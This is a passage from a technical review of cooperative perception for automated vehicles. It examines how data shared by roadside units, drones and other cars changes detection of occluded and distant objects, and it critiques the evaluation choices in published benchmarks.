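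"FFBL" stands for "fuse first, bind later". When a system tracks objects over time, it has to decide whether a partner's entry is useful and which existing track that entry continues. If it makes both decisions with a single match, one mistake can spoil both the detection and the track. FFBL-Coop merges the evidence first and assigns identities only after it has refined the boxes.

To measure occlusion, Wu and Bai project the labelled boxes of all objects into the ego vehicle's images. For each car, they calculate

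occlusion = (area of the car's outline that nearer boxes cover) / (total area of the car's outline)

adding up the areas if the car appears in several images. Suppose that a car's outline covers 6,000 pixels and the outline of a nearer van overlaps 1,500 of them. The occlusion is 0.25. Wu and Bai call a car "occluded" at 0.2 or above and "light" below that.

They then compare the full system with a reduced version that ignores the partner's entries inside the ego vehicle's images. AP here is averaged over four matching distances (0.5 m to 4 m between the centres of the predicted and true boxes) and covers only cars within 50 m.

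| Dataset and group | Cars | Reduced version, AP | Full system, AP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-Seq, light | 2,981 | 64.6 | 68.8 | 4.2 |
| V2X-Seq, occluded | 2,618 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 5.1 |
| Griffin-25M, light | 6,528 | 35.5 | 56.4 | 20.9 |
| Griffin-25M, occluded | 1,683 | 0.9 | 39.2 | 38.3 |

Griffin-25M is part of Griffin, the simulated dataset that pairs a vehicle with a drone. The drone sees traffic from above, so it makes sense that it helps most with cars hidden by other cars. The gain is much smaller in the real data of V2X-Seq, with almost no difference between the two groups.

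### What the FFBL-Coop gains measure

The reduced version still receives the partner's boxes for everything outside the ego vehicle's images. The gains in the table therefore measure the benefit of only one part of sharing, and sharing as a whole could help considerably more. The table could also overstate that part's benefit, because Wu and Bai switched it off in a trained system without retraining. A network trained with a partner's hints may do worse without them than one that never had them.

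The baseline with no sharing is an earlier published system, with quoted scores of 16.6 AP on V2X-Seq and 37.5 on Griffin-25M. FFBL-Coop scores 54.8 and 65.3. However, the systems have different designs, so the differences of 38.2 and 27.8 points include years of better engineering as well as the benefit of a partner.

Wu and Bai also sorted the cars by whose cameras cover their positions. A camera "covers" any position that falls within its image, even if something blocks the view.

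| Dataset | Covered by | Cars | Reduced version, AP | Full system, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-Seq | Ego vehicle only | 1,673 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| V2X-Seq | Partner only | 2,699 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| V2X-Seq | Both | 1,227 | 39.2 | 53.5 |
| Griffin-25M | Ego vehicle only | 178 | 18.6 | 17.7 |
| Griffin-25M | Partner only | 1,569 | 54.9 | 55.6 |
| Griffin-25M | Both | 4,959 | 42.2 | 72.1 |

Nearly all the measured gain comes from positions that both sets of cameras cover. At these positions, a partner can reveal a car that an obstacle hides from the ego vehicle, although a closer or clearer view would also raise the score. These positions contain 74% of the cars in Griffin-25M but only 22% in V2X-Seq, the real dataset, and Wu and Bai give this difference as one reason the overall gain is smaller on V2X-Seq.

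In V2X-Seq, 2,699 of the 5,599 cars (48%) appear only in the partner's images. Much of the partner's benefit there comes from a wider field of view, which the ego vehicle could get from more sensors of its own. The car that recorded V2X-Seq has a LiDAR with a 360-degree view (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026, *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*), but Wu and Bai's system doesn't use it.

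These partner-only cars also make the occlusion groups hard to interpret. The two V2X-Seq groups total 5,599, so they must include the 2,699 cars that the ego vehicle's cameras don't cover. But the occlusion formula requires an outline in the ego vehicle's images, and these cars don't have one. At least 81 of them must be in the "light" group, since the "occluded" group has only 2,618 members.

The scores suggest that the true number is much higher. The reduced version scores 64.6 on the "light" group, close to its 62.9 on partner-only cars, and 33.3 on the "occluded" group, close to its 34.9 on cars that only the ego vehicle's cameras cover. If the software gave an occlusion of zero to any car without an outline, most of the "light" group would be cars that the ego vehicle's cameras could not have seen at all. The similar gains of 4.2 and 5.1 points would then be poor evidence that occlusion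 makes little difference. The same check isn't possible on Griffin-25M, where the occlusion groups contain 8,211 cars and the coverage groups 6,706.

The occlusion measure also counts only labelled boxes as obstacles, so a car completely hidden by a building can have an occlusion of zero. The "occluded" group combines cars that are one-fifth covered with cars that are entirely out of sight, although most of the safety case for sharing concerns the fully hidden cars.

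AP is also hard to split by visibility because, as Wan, Keen and Vinel point out, a false alarm doesn't correspond to any real object and so can't be classed as visible or hidden. When Wu and Bai score either visible or hidden cars, they ignore the other group and any detections that match it, but they count the false alarms in both scores. This may be why FFBL-Coop scores 65.3 on Griffin-25M overall but only 56.4 and 39.2 on the two groups. Gains within a group are more informative than comparisons between groups.

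The Griffin-25M results are good evidence that a view from above can recover many partly covered cars in simulation. The V2X-Seq results show a modest gain from merging evidence inside the ego vehicle's own field of view. That gain is larger for distant cars than for near ones, so it doesn't come purely from overcoming occlusion.

### When the roadside view does most of the work

The FFBL-Coop study doesn't score the partner alone under the same conditions, which makes it harder to tell whether combining viewpoints helps or one viewpoint is just better. *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (Zimmer, Wardana and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison at a busy intersection in Germany. The car has one camera and one LiDAR, while the roadside equipment has several cameras, a LiDAR and an elevated view. The system produces a feature map for each side and merges the two maps by keeping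 the larger value at every point.

They report mAP separately for the fields of view of two roadside cameras, South 1 and South 2. They also divide the objects into three levels of difficulty. With cameras and LiDAR together, the scores are:

| Area and objects | Vehicle only | Roadside only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| South 2, all objects | 76.40 | 87.01 | 90.76 |
| South 2, hard objects | 73.12 | 81.69 | 79.94 |
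| South 1, all objects | 76.19 | 84.13 | 84.05 |
| South 1, hard objects | 39.71 | 49.56 | 55.14 |

Zimmer and colleagues emphasise that combining vehicle and roadside data in South 2 scores 14.36 points more than the vehicle alone. The roadside sensors alone score 10.61 points more than the vehicle, so most of that gain does not require combining data. In South 1, adding the vehicle's data to the roadside data made no difference overall. The car could have done about as well using only the roadside detections, at least within this area. This is encouraging for simple systems in which a roadside unit sends a finished list of objects.

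In South 2, the vehicle scored 80.11 with its LiDAR alone and 76.40 when it also used its camera. The gain from cooperation falls to 10.65 points when measured against the higher, LiDAR-only score.

It is less clear whether combining the viewpoints helps with hard objects, which are not necessarily hidden. The combined system scores 1.75 points below the roadside sensors in South 2 and 5.58 points above them in South 1. The dataset consists of eight ten-second scenes, with a tenth of the data set aside for testing, so a few hard objects could account for either result. Limiting the scores to areas that a roadside camera covers also favours the roadside sensors.

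In one test scene from Zimmer and colleagues, the vehicle alone detects 23 road users and the combined system detects 25. They attribute the difference to occlusion and the vehicle's limited field of view. The increase is small, but it could be important if either of the extra road users was about to enter the vehicle's path. The example doesn't establish how often that happens. Other scenes in the dataset show more serious cases, including several pedestrians behind a truck and others behind vehicles making U-turns. The roadside sensors have a view of these pedestrians, but Zimmer and colleagues do not report how many their system detected.

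### Hidden pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians and cyclists are the strongest reason for seeing around obstacles, but very few detection results for them separate those who are hidden from those who are visible. In August 2026, Wan, Keen and Vinel wrote that most studies still used evaluation methods designed for single vehicles.

Their own study is a rare exception. They trained a LiDAR detector on V2X-Seq and ran it separately on the vehicle's data and the roadside data. They then corrected the relative pose of the two sensors by lining up objects that both had detected, and merged the boxes by late fusion. The table gives recall for the vehicle alone and then with sharing.

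| | Fully visible to vehicle | Partly visible | Fully invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 67.7% → 62.9% | 64.9% → 75.5% | 52.3% → 91.0% |
| Cyclists | 53.5% → 68.0% | 60.6% → 72.9% | 41.5% → 88.1% |
| Pedestrians | 49.4% → 69.3% | 41.9% → 72.9% | 35.5% → 62.3% |

Sharing raises recall on "fully invisible" pedestrians by 26.8 points and recall on cyclists by 46.6. Several problems with these figures weaken what at first looks like the best available evidence that sharing recovers hidden people on real roads.

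The vehicle alone found more than half of the cars labelled "fully invisible", so the label can't mean that its sensors picked up nothing from those cars. With sharing, recall is also far higher on invisible cars than on visible ones, which is strange because the system still uses the vehicle's own detections.

The results for pedestrians and cyclists are harder to explain. The roadside detector alone found 17.5% of the invisible pedestrians, and the vehicle's detector alone found 35.5%. Late fusion only selects from boxes the two detectors already produced, so it should find at most 53.0%, even if they never found the same pedestrian, but the reported figure is 62.3%. For invisible cyclists, the maximum would be 53.2%, and the reported figure is 88.1%. Recall exceeds both limits even without pose correction, which could turn some near misses into matches. The three sets of scores may cover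 different objects or use different matching rules.

AP rose much less than recall, possibly because sharing also added false alarms. With sharing, AP increased from 35.7 to 39.6 for pedestrians, from 42.7 to 51.6 for cyclists and from 62.1 to 65.9 for cars. An increase in recall is plausible and fits the visibility measurements at the Waterloo roundabout, but the sizes of the recall gains are too doubtful to use in a safety estimate.

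Other studies score pedestrians separately but don't divide them by occlusion. They suggest that sharing helps pedestrian detection less than car detection, at least by AP. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) compiles results for V2X-Real, the real dataset with two cars and two roadside units. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the benchmark's own fusion methods raise car AP from 35.9 to between 47.6 and 60.3, and pedestrian AP from 13.1 to between 14.1 and 18.6. The pedestrian results are somewhat better at a threshold of 0.3, where AP rises from 25.5 to between 30.0 and 36.7. The detectors therefore find some pedestrians but don't place the small boxes accurately enough to count at 0.5.

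Newer methods in the same compilation reach up to 28.0 AP for pedestrians at the 0.5 threshold. They use different detectors from the benchmark's, and the compilation doesn't include scores for those detectors without sharing, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from cooperation.

The TruckV2X simulations show a similar gap between what partners can see and what detectors find. With a car as the ego vehicle and an IoU threshold of 0.5, early fusion raises AP from 46.0 to 77.0 for cars and vans, and from 3.4 to 11.7 for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The second increase is proportionally large, but 11.7 is still very poor, and Xie and colleagues had excluded the hardest cases from the test by removing pedestrians and cyclists with fewer than five LiDAR points.

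Pooling data before detection seems to be particularly useful for these small objects. In TruckV2X, early fusion reaches 11.7 AP for them, compared with 7.9 for late fusion. Ning and colleagues found a wider gap when they combined data from the eight roadside units at Waterloo, without the shuttle. Merging the camera and LiDAR data before detection gave an AP of 61.8 for pedestrians and cyclists, while merging finished detections gave 34.4. Their test frames were randomly selected from the same recordings as the training frames, which probably raises both scores. Pooling helps because a typical pedestrian returned 11 points to a single unit and 20 to all the units together. Systems that use only the standard messages are limited to late fusion, so they lose this advantage for the road users who return the fewest points.

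## How much farther can a vehicle detect objects with shared data?

A partner can also help when nothing blocks the ego vehicle's view. A LiDAR with beams 0.2 degrees apart gets about 22 points from the rear of a car 100 m away. A partner with the same sensor 20 m from that car gets 25 times as many, roughly 550, because the number of points falls with the square of the distance. At the same distances, the partner gets about 170 points from a pedestrian, while the ego vehicle gets seven.

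The extra range depends on where the vehicle sharing its data is. If two vehicles can each detect cars reliably up to 80 m away, and one drives 70 m ahead of the other, the rear vehicle can know about cars up to 150 m ahead. A vehicle gains no forward range from a partner 70 m behind it.

### Sparse points or a blocked view?

A vehicle may fail to detect a car 80 m away because the car returns too few LiDAR points, which a denser LiDAR could fix, or because a lorry blocks the view.

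Studies that group results by distance mix the effects of occlusion and sparse sensor data. More traffic tends to lie between the ego vehicle and a distant object, so distant objects are more often hidden as well as sparsely sampled. Most benchmarks also combine the labels from all participants, so the 50–100 m group includes cars that the ego vehicle had no line of sight to. FFBL-Coop's gain on V2X-Seq, for example, grows from 1.3 points within 20 m to 6.7 at 40–50 m, but Wu and Bai caution that these results don't isolate the causes. A test could reduce this problem by scoring only the distant objects that the ego vehicle has a clear view of, but none of the results by distance below are restricted this way.

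### Two cars on real roads

The early evidence from real roads comes from *V2V4Real*, by Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023). They drove a Tesla and a Ford around Columbus, Ohio, no more than 150 m apart, each with a 32-beam LiDAR on the roof. The number of LiDAR points on each labelled object dropped steeply with distance when they used only the Tesla's data, but stayed high even at 100 m when they added the Ford's.

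They then tested detectors with the Tesla as the ego vehicle, treating cars, vans, lorries and buses as one class. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. CoBEVT, which uses intermediate fusion, scored highest overall.

| Distance from ego vehicle | Alone | Late fusion | Early fusion | CoBEVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 69.2 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| 30–50 m | 29.3 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 52.1 |
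| 50–100 m | 4.8 | 36.2 | 47.6 | 49.1 |

CoBEVT's gain rises from 13.1 points within 30 m to 44.3 points beyond 50 m. Late fusion gains 31.4 points beyond 50 m and sends about 3 kilobytes per frame, compared with 200 kilobytes for CoBEVT's compressed features. This is encouraging for systems that use the standard messages.

The Tesla's score beyond 50 m is as low as 4.8 partly because of the test. A 32-beam LiDAR is sparse by current standards, and the labels include vehicles that only the Ford's sensors detected. Sparse points probably explain more of the gain here than they would in a city, since about 80% of the data comes from highways, which normally have less occlusion, according to *Collective Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2024). However, Xu, Xia and colleagues picked the 67 scenes by hand from 19 hours of driving, so the scenes may not be typical of either road type.

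The long-range gain is also sensitive to delay. When the Ford's data arrived 100 ms late, CoBEVT's score fell from 49.1 to 30.5 beyond 50 m, but only from 82.3 to 80.3 within 30 m. Close to the Tesla, its own current measurements can correct the Ford's outdated ones. Farther away, the Tesla has few measurements of its own, and a car at 108 km/h moves 3 m in 100 ms.

*CoST* (2025) later reported a similar gain on the same data, with AP at 50–100 m rising from 8.9 for the ego vehicle alone to 52.1 with its fusion method. The method also uses earlier frames, so some of the improvement comes from those frames rather than from the partner.

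The same paper reports much smaller gains on DAIR-V2X, where the partner is a roadside unit. At 50–100 m, the car alone scores 38.9, CoST scores 47.7 and plain late fusion scores highest, at 53.0. One intermediate method, DiscoNet, scores 37.0, slightly below the car alone. The car starts from a much higher score than the Tesla did, which leaves less to gain. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* reports that in simulated traffic with many connected cars, the roadside unit adds only 1.2 points beyond 30 m. So the 44 points from V2V4Real are not typical of long-range sharing.

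### A drone as the partner

*V2U4Real* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second car with a drone. The drone flew 50 m above the ground and within 100 m horizontally of the ego vehicle, over city streets, campuses and rural roads in China. Both vehicles carried 128-beam LiDARs. The table gives AP for cars and trucks at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first with synchronised data and then with simulated delays of up to one second. CoAlign and DSRC are intermediate-fusion methods.

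| | 0–50 m | 50–100 m | 0–50 m, delayed | 50–100 m, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 40.1 | 15.5 | 40.1 | 15.5 |
| Drone alone | 36.7 | 19.7 | 36.7 | 19.7 |
| Late fusion | 49.3 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 13.9 |
| Early fusion | 57.5 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 20.3 |
| CoAlign | 63.2 | 30.2 | 56.6 | 29.7 |
| DSRC | 59.6 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues summarise the long-range gain as up to 10 points, which roughly matches their harder test data but understates the gain on their validation data. On the test data, the best method, early fusion, raises the score at 50–100 m from 10.1 to 20.6. On the validation data, shown in the table, DSRC beats the vehicle alone by 17.7 points and the drone alone by 13.5.

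The drone helps more with near objects than with distant ones, unlike the second car in V2V4Real. CoAlign gains 23.1 points within 50 m and 14.7 beyond that. This may be because the drone flies 50 m up, so it is never much closer than 50 m to anything on the road and can't record an object as densely as a car 20 m away can. Its main advantage is looking down over obstacles, which helps at any distance.

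Late fusion barely extends the range here. It adds 1.2 points beyond 50 m and scores lower at that distance than the drone alone, probably because merging the vehicle's detections with the drone's adds false alarms or duplicate boxes.

Delay hurts the simpler methods most. With delayed data, both late and early fusion score below the vehicle alone within 50 m. CoAlign and DSRC lose only 0.5 and 2.0 points at 50–100 m, far less than CoBEVT lost on V2V4Real. Better methods may be part of the reason, but slower traffic would have the same effect because objects move less during the delay. With delayed data, late fusion scores below the vehicle alone in both distance groups but slightly above it overall (28.1 against 27.5), so small differences in this table don't mean much.

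The vehicle's own score depends heavily on which objects the labels include. With the same type of detector, PointPillars, it scores 67.1 against the labels from its own LiDAR and 27.5 against the combined labels from the vehicle and the drone. The two tests also use different areas and grid sizes, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, much of the drop is probably due to objects on which the vehicle has no usable data.

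### How Long-SCOPE exchanges objects instead of maps

Most intermediate-fusion methods build a feature map of the ground, and the number of cells in that map grows with the square of its range. With 1 m cells, a map that reaches 50 m in each direction has 10,000 cells, and one that reaches 150 m has 90,000. Tripling the range therefore takes nine times the computation and, without compression or selection, nine times the bandwidth, even though most of the extra cells contain no road users.

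*Long-SCOPE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the map. It uses only cameras, and each participant represents candidate objects as "queries". Each query holds the object's estimated position and other physical properties, along with learned features that describe its appearance. The amount of data therefore depends on the number of objects, and a participant usually sends fewer than 100 queries.

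Camera systems of this kind normally start with queries at fixed positions and let the network move them towards real objects. This works poorly at long range because distant objects are small and few, so most queries start far from any of them. Long-SCOPE adds as many as 40 queries where a detector finds something in the image. To place these queries on the road, it also has to estimate each object's distance.

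Distance is hard to judge from one image. For cameras mounted high up, Long-SCOPE instead predicts the object's height above the ground, which varies much less, and works out the distance from the angle of the line of sight:

distance = (camera height − object height) / (drop of the line of sight per metre)

If a roadside camera is 7 m up, the centre of a car is 0.8 m up, and the line of sight drops 0.062 m per metre, the car is (7 − 0.8) / 0.062 = 100 m away. An error of 0.1 m in the predicted height changes that distance by 1.6 m. For a camera 1.5 m up on a car, the same error would change it by 14 m, so Long-SCOPE's vehicles estimate distance directly from the image. In a test of a drone working alone in the simulated Griffin data, calculating distance from height gave an AP of 18.2 at 50–100 m, compared with 11.6 for direct estimates and 9.2 for fixed queries only.

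The ego vehicle must then decide which of the partner's queries describe objects it has already found. Matching by position alone is unreliable at long range. If the partner's heading is off by one degree, an object 100 m from the partner appears 1.7 m to the side of its true position, and errors in estimated distance can be larger. SparseCoop, the system that Long-SCOPE builds on, matches queries only within 15 or 30 m of the ego vehicle. It adds all queries farther away to the list without matching them, which creates duplicates.

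Long-SCOPE matches objects by comparing each one together with its neighbours. If a white van is between two cars and the partner's heading is wrong, all three shift together, so their arrangement stays the same. The network first updates each object's query using the positions and features of the queries around it. It then compares the queries of all participants without using their absolute positions and calculates a probability for each possible match. It accepts a match only if each query is the other's best candidate and the probability is high enough. The system merges matched queries and keeps unmatched ones as objects that only the partner has found.

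Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the system on V2X-Seq and extended the usual 50 m limit to 150 m. They calculated AP using centre distance instead of IoU, so the scores aren't comparable with those from V2V4Real or V2U4Real.

| Method | 0–50 m | 50–100 m | 100–150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 31.8 | 17.8 | 5.0 |
| V2X-ViT (feature map) | 42.1 | 23.1 | 5.4 |
| SparseCoop | 51.5 | 22.9 | 3.1 |
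| Long-SCOPE without the new matching | 53.0 | 24.3 | 4.1 |
| Long-SCOPE | 53.2 | 33.9 | 11.3 |

The new matching makes almost no difference within 50 m but nearly triples the score at 100–150 m. The result is less clear on Griffin, where Long-SCOPE scores 59.7 within 50 m and 15.1 at 50–100 m. Removing the new matching slightly raises the 50–100 m score, to 15.5. Most of the improvement at that range comes from the better starting positions, since removing them cuts the score to 8.3.

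An AP of 11.3 is still very low, though it is about twice that of the best competitor. A car could use such detections as a cue to scan more carefully, but it couldn't rely on them to detect a stopped vehicle.

On Griffin, Long-SCOPE sends 0.19 megabytes (1.5 megabits) per second, which would fit on a DSRC link. V2X-ViT sends 17 times as much. Long-SCOPE saves little computation at Griffin's 100 m range, where it processes 7.7 frames per second and V2X-ViT processes 7.5.

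These results compare methods of sharing with each other but not with the ego vehicle alone, so they don't show how much sharing extends detection range. Wang, Xu and colleagues do report single-participant scores on Griffin. At 50–100 m, the vehicle alone scores 5.2, the drone alone 18.2, and the two together 15.1. The drone's higher score alone probably doesn't mean that sharing did harm, because each participant working alone was most likely scored on its own labels, which is an easier test.

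### Finding an object and locating it

A detector can find a distant car but place it too inaccurately for the detection to count, so it may still provide some useful information at long range even when its AP there is low.

For a car 4.5 m long, an IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts a correctly sized box that is up to 1.5 m too far forward or back, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts one that is up to 0.8 m off. In V2V4Real, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts CoBEVT's score at 50–100 m from 49.1 to 19.5. On DAIR-V2X, the same change cuts CoST's long-range gain from 8.8 points to 1.3. Much of the benefit of sharing data at these distances therefore comes from learning that a vehicle exists and roughly where it is.

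Wu and Bai show the same thing more directly by scoring one set of detections at four tolerances. On V2X-Seq, FFBL-Coop gets 20.0 AP when the centre of the box must be within 0.5 m of the true position, 50.0 at 1 m, 70.1 at 2 m and 79.3 at 4 m. For cars 40–50 m away, the score at 0.5 m is only 10.9.

*LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a metric for camera detectors that tolerates errors along the camera's line of sight up to a set limit, so it can score detection separately from distance estimation. With shared data, however, the camera may belong to a partner. If a roadside camera looks across the road and its distance estimate for a car is wrong, the error is sideways from the ego vehicle's point of view, and the car may appear to be in another lane.

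How much precision a vehicle needs depends on the decision:

- **Slowing down early:** A car that learns of a queue 300 m ahead can ease off the accelerator even if the position is wrong by 4 m. Its own sensors can measure the queue more precisely as it gets closer.
- **Overtaking:** The car mainly needs to know whether anything is coming. An error of 4 m is small compared with the 400 m of clear road in the earlier example. Speed matters too, but the average error of 1.1 m/s that Wu and Bai report on V2X-Seq would add up to only 9 m over eight seconds.
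- **Choosing a lane:** A lane is about 3.5 m wide, so a sideways error of 2 m can put a broken-down car in the wrong one. A detection that counts as correct at a tolerance of 2 or 4 m may be useless for this decision.
- **Emergency braking:** If a car brakes at 7 m/s² at the last possible moment for an obstacle that is 4 m closer than reported, it hits the obstacle at 27 km/h.

For braking, it is usually safer to report an obstacle as slightly too close than slightly too far away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took this into account in tests on the TUMTraf V2X intersection data, using only objects that the ego vehicle could at least partly see. With LiDAR alone, adding the roadside data raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. Under an overlap score that gave more weight to the side of each object nearest the car, the gain almost disappeared (55.1 for the vehicle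 alone and 55.8 with sharing), because the shared boxes tended to be slightly too far away. With cameras and LiDAR together, most of the gain remained under this score (60.9 to 68.4).

A half-degree error in the ego vehicle's own heading also shifts the estimated position of an object 150 m away sideways by 1.3 m, however accurate the partner's measurement was.

### How far the tests reach

At 130 km/h, a car needs about 111 m to stop on a dry road and 181 m on a wet one, under the assumptions used earlier. V2V4Real and V2U4Real both score detections only up to 100 m. Their results are relevant to driving in towns and on ordinary roads, where 100 m is plenty, but they don't cover even the dry stopping distance on a fast motorway.

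Long-SCOPE's farthest group, 100–150 m, includes the dry distance but not the wet one, and its data come from urban intersections, not motorways. Wang, Xu and colleagues halved the width and height of the camera images before processing them, so higher-resolution images might improve detection. In simulation, the OPV2V benchmark scores detection of objects up to 140 m ahead and behind, but it combines all distances into one result.

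No published test seems to compare a vehicle's detection with and without shared data for objects more than 150 m away. Overtaking requires detection at 400 m, well beyond the distances researchers have tested. Some datasets cover fast roads or long distances. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists OTVIC, which records cars and roadside equipment exchanging data at 70–110 km/h, and RoScenes, which covers up to 800 m of road. But RoScenes contains only roadside views, so it can't show how much shared data extends a vehicle's range.

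Better onboard sensors haven't solved the problem either. *TruckDrive* (2026), a single-vehicle dataset, comes from a truck with seven long-range LiDARs and has 3D labels up to 400 m away. Leading models perform 31% to 99% worse on its 3D tasks beyond 150 m. Data from a partner could therefore help a lot at these distances, although models designed for long range might close some of the gap without it.

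There is even less evidence for pedestrians and cyclists. V2V4Real, V2U4Real and Long-SCOPE report results by distance only for motor vehicles. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) shows why small road users are harder to detect. In its recordings, vehicles still return up to 100 points at 100 m, while the number of points on pedestrians and two-wheelers drops sharply at around 70 m. *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026) scores pedestrians by distance and finds that AP mostly stays between 10 and 16 at every range. The paper attributes this to pedestrians returning few points even when they are close. If so, sharing has to improve the detection of nearby pedestrians before its effect on distant ones matters much.

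Testing detection at longer range may not require new recordings. V2V4Real's two cars, a Tesla and a Ford, were up to 150 m apart, their LiDARs had a rated range of 200 m, and annotators labelled each car's data separately. When the Ford was well ahead of the Tesla, its labels could include vehicles far beyond the 100 m limit of the published scores.

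## Why do studies disagree about the size of the benefit?

Published gains differ widely, even on the same data. On DAIR-V2X, Yu and colleagues found in 2022 that late fusion raised AP by 12.9 points, but *DI-V2X* (2023) and *V2X-DGPE* (2025) both report that it lowered AP by 1.5 points. *ViCo3D* reports a gain of 13.0 points from its own intermediate-fusion method. Zhao, Tang and Zhang audited such results in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* and measured a gain of 7.1 points.

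The table gives AP on DAIR-V2X, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 in the three later studies.

| Study | Method | Vehicle alone | With sharing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Late fusion | 35.1 | 48.0 | 12.9 |
| *V2X-DGPE* | Late fusion | 65.2 | 63.7 | −1.5 |
| *V2X-DGPE* | Early fusion | 65.2 | 76.6 | 11.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | V2X-ViT | 68.5 | 75.6 | 7.1 |
| *ViCo3D* | ViCo3D | 69.8 | 82.8 | 13.0 |

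*DI-V2X* suggests that pose error caused its loss, but Yu and colleagues saw a large gain on the same dataset. The difference in starting scores is probably more important. The vehicle alone scored 35.1 in 2022 and between 65 and 70 in the later studies, so late fusion had much less to add and its false alarms mattered more. Better detectors, different labels or a different test area could each have raised the starting score, but these results don't show which did.

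Whether a method appears to help can also depend on the IoU threshold. *V2X-DGPE* reports that V2VNet, an intermediate-fusion method, scores 5.6 points above the vehicle alone at a threshold of 0.5 but 6.7 points below it at 0.7.

### How the audit worked

Zhao and colleagues had no fusion method of their own to promote. They used one type of system throughout, a PointPillars LiDAR detector with V2X-ViT fusion (an intermediate method that uses attention), and tested it on three datasets:

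- V2X-Sim, with the roadside unit restored because the public versions they found leave it out
- DAIR-V2X, for cars only, divided so that no scene appears in both the training and the test data
- V2X-Real, which has two cars and two roadside units

Researchers removed partners, added errors to the vehicles' poses, corrupted one partner's data, changed the scoring rules, and compared frames that had many partners with frames that had few.

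Results from one type of detector may not apply to others, and the audit includes few repeated runs. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same V2X-Real model twice, it scored 40.3 mAP and then 39.0, so a difference of about a point between two models could be chance. They also used their own splits of V2X-Sim and DAIR-V2X, so there are no published scores to check theirs against.

Published scores for V2X-Real don't match. Xiang and colleagues reported 35.8 for the design that scored 40.3 in the audit. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher score to longer training and denser LiDAR data. The training explanation is doubtful, since they trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and Xiang and colleagues describe using 80.

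Whatever the cause, a difference like this can be larger than the differences between fusion methods. In the published results, F-Cooper trails AttFuse, another intermediate method, by 4.0 points. After Zhao and colleagues retrained both, they differed by 0.1 points.

### Simulated traffic with plenty of partners

The results on V2X-Sim seem to show that a roadside unit is nearly worthless:

| What the ego vehicle receives | AP |
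|---|---|
| Data from all partners | 94.8 |
| Data from other vehicles but not the roadside unit | 94.7 |
| Data from all partners, one of them corrupted | 94.1 |
| Data from all partners except the corrupted one | 93.9 |
| Nothing | 88.4 |

Removing all partners lowers the score by 6.4 points, but removing only the roadside unit lowers it by 0.1. The simulated roads have so many connected vehicles that at least one can usually detect whatever the roadside unit detects. Between 23% and 25% of the monitored area is visible only to the roadside unit, but that part contains just 5.8% of the area that labelled objects occupy. The roadside unit adds more beyond 30 m, but still only 1.2 points.

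A single car at a real junction may have no other connected vehicle nearby, so the 0.1-point figure is a poor guide to what a roadside unit would add there. The 6.4-point figure may not apply elsewhere either. In the UMC study, the vehicle alone scored only 51.9 on V2X-Sim, and early fusion added 15.9 points.

Having so many partners also hides the harm done by bad data. When Zhao and colleagues added strong random noise to one partner's features, AP fell by only 0.7 points, and removing that partner didn't help. Two filters designed to ignore partners whose data seem untrustworthy lowered AP by 13.3 and 21.1 points because they mostly discarded good data. A deliberate attack could do much more damage than random noise, but the audit didn't test one.

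The pose-noise test has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues compared two models they had trained to tolerate pose errors, one of which also corrected each vehicle's pose by lining up the vehicle's features with the roadside unit's. This model's AP fell from 91 to 82 as the typical position error grew from zero to 1.0 m. The uncorrected model's AP fell from 90 to 85 as the error grew to 0.6 m. The correction raised AP by only about one point at every error level where they tested both models.

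Explicit pose correction might help more on a real road. In the simulation, the roadside unit's pose was always exact, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fusion network was already using it as a reference, which left little to correct. They didn't test this by adding errors to the roadside unit's pose.

The same test gives a reason to doubt the 6.4-point gain. Even with perfect poses, the two noise-tolerant models scored only about 2 to 3 points above the single vehicle's 88.4. The comparison is rough because the 88.4 comes from a different model, trained only on perfect poses. But it suggests that preparing a system for realistic errors could remove much of the benefit measured in clean simulation.

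### Gains of 7.1, 14.6 and 1.6 points on real data

The gains are larger on real data. On DAIR-V2X, adding the roadside unit raised car AP by 7.1 points in the audit's own test. For V2X-Real, Zhao and colleagues quote a gain of 14.6 points from Xiang and colleagues. That gain is averaged over three classes and comes from the best of the benchmark's five methods. Xiang and colleagues scored objects up to 100 m ahead and behind and 40 m to each side.

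| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | Alone | Late fusion | Early fusion | V2X-ViT | Gain with V2X-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 35.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 | 60.3 | 24.4 |
| Pedestrians | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| Trucks | 14.5 | 14.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Mean of the three | 21.2 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 14.6 |

Late fusion, the only kind that standard messages support, gains 1.8 points on average. Sharing improves pedestrian detection by at most 5.5 points.

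Zhao and colleagues first tested V2X-Real with their own scoring rules, which merged all the classes into one and covered a symmetric 76.8 m window instead of the official 100 m range. Under these rules, sharing raised AP by only 1.6 points, from 19.4 to 21.0. A road authority that saw only this result might decide that roadside sensors weren't worth buying.

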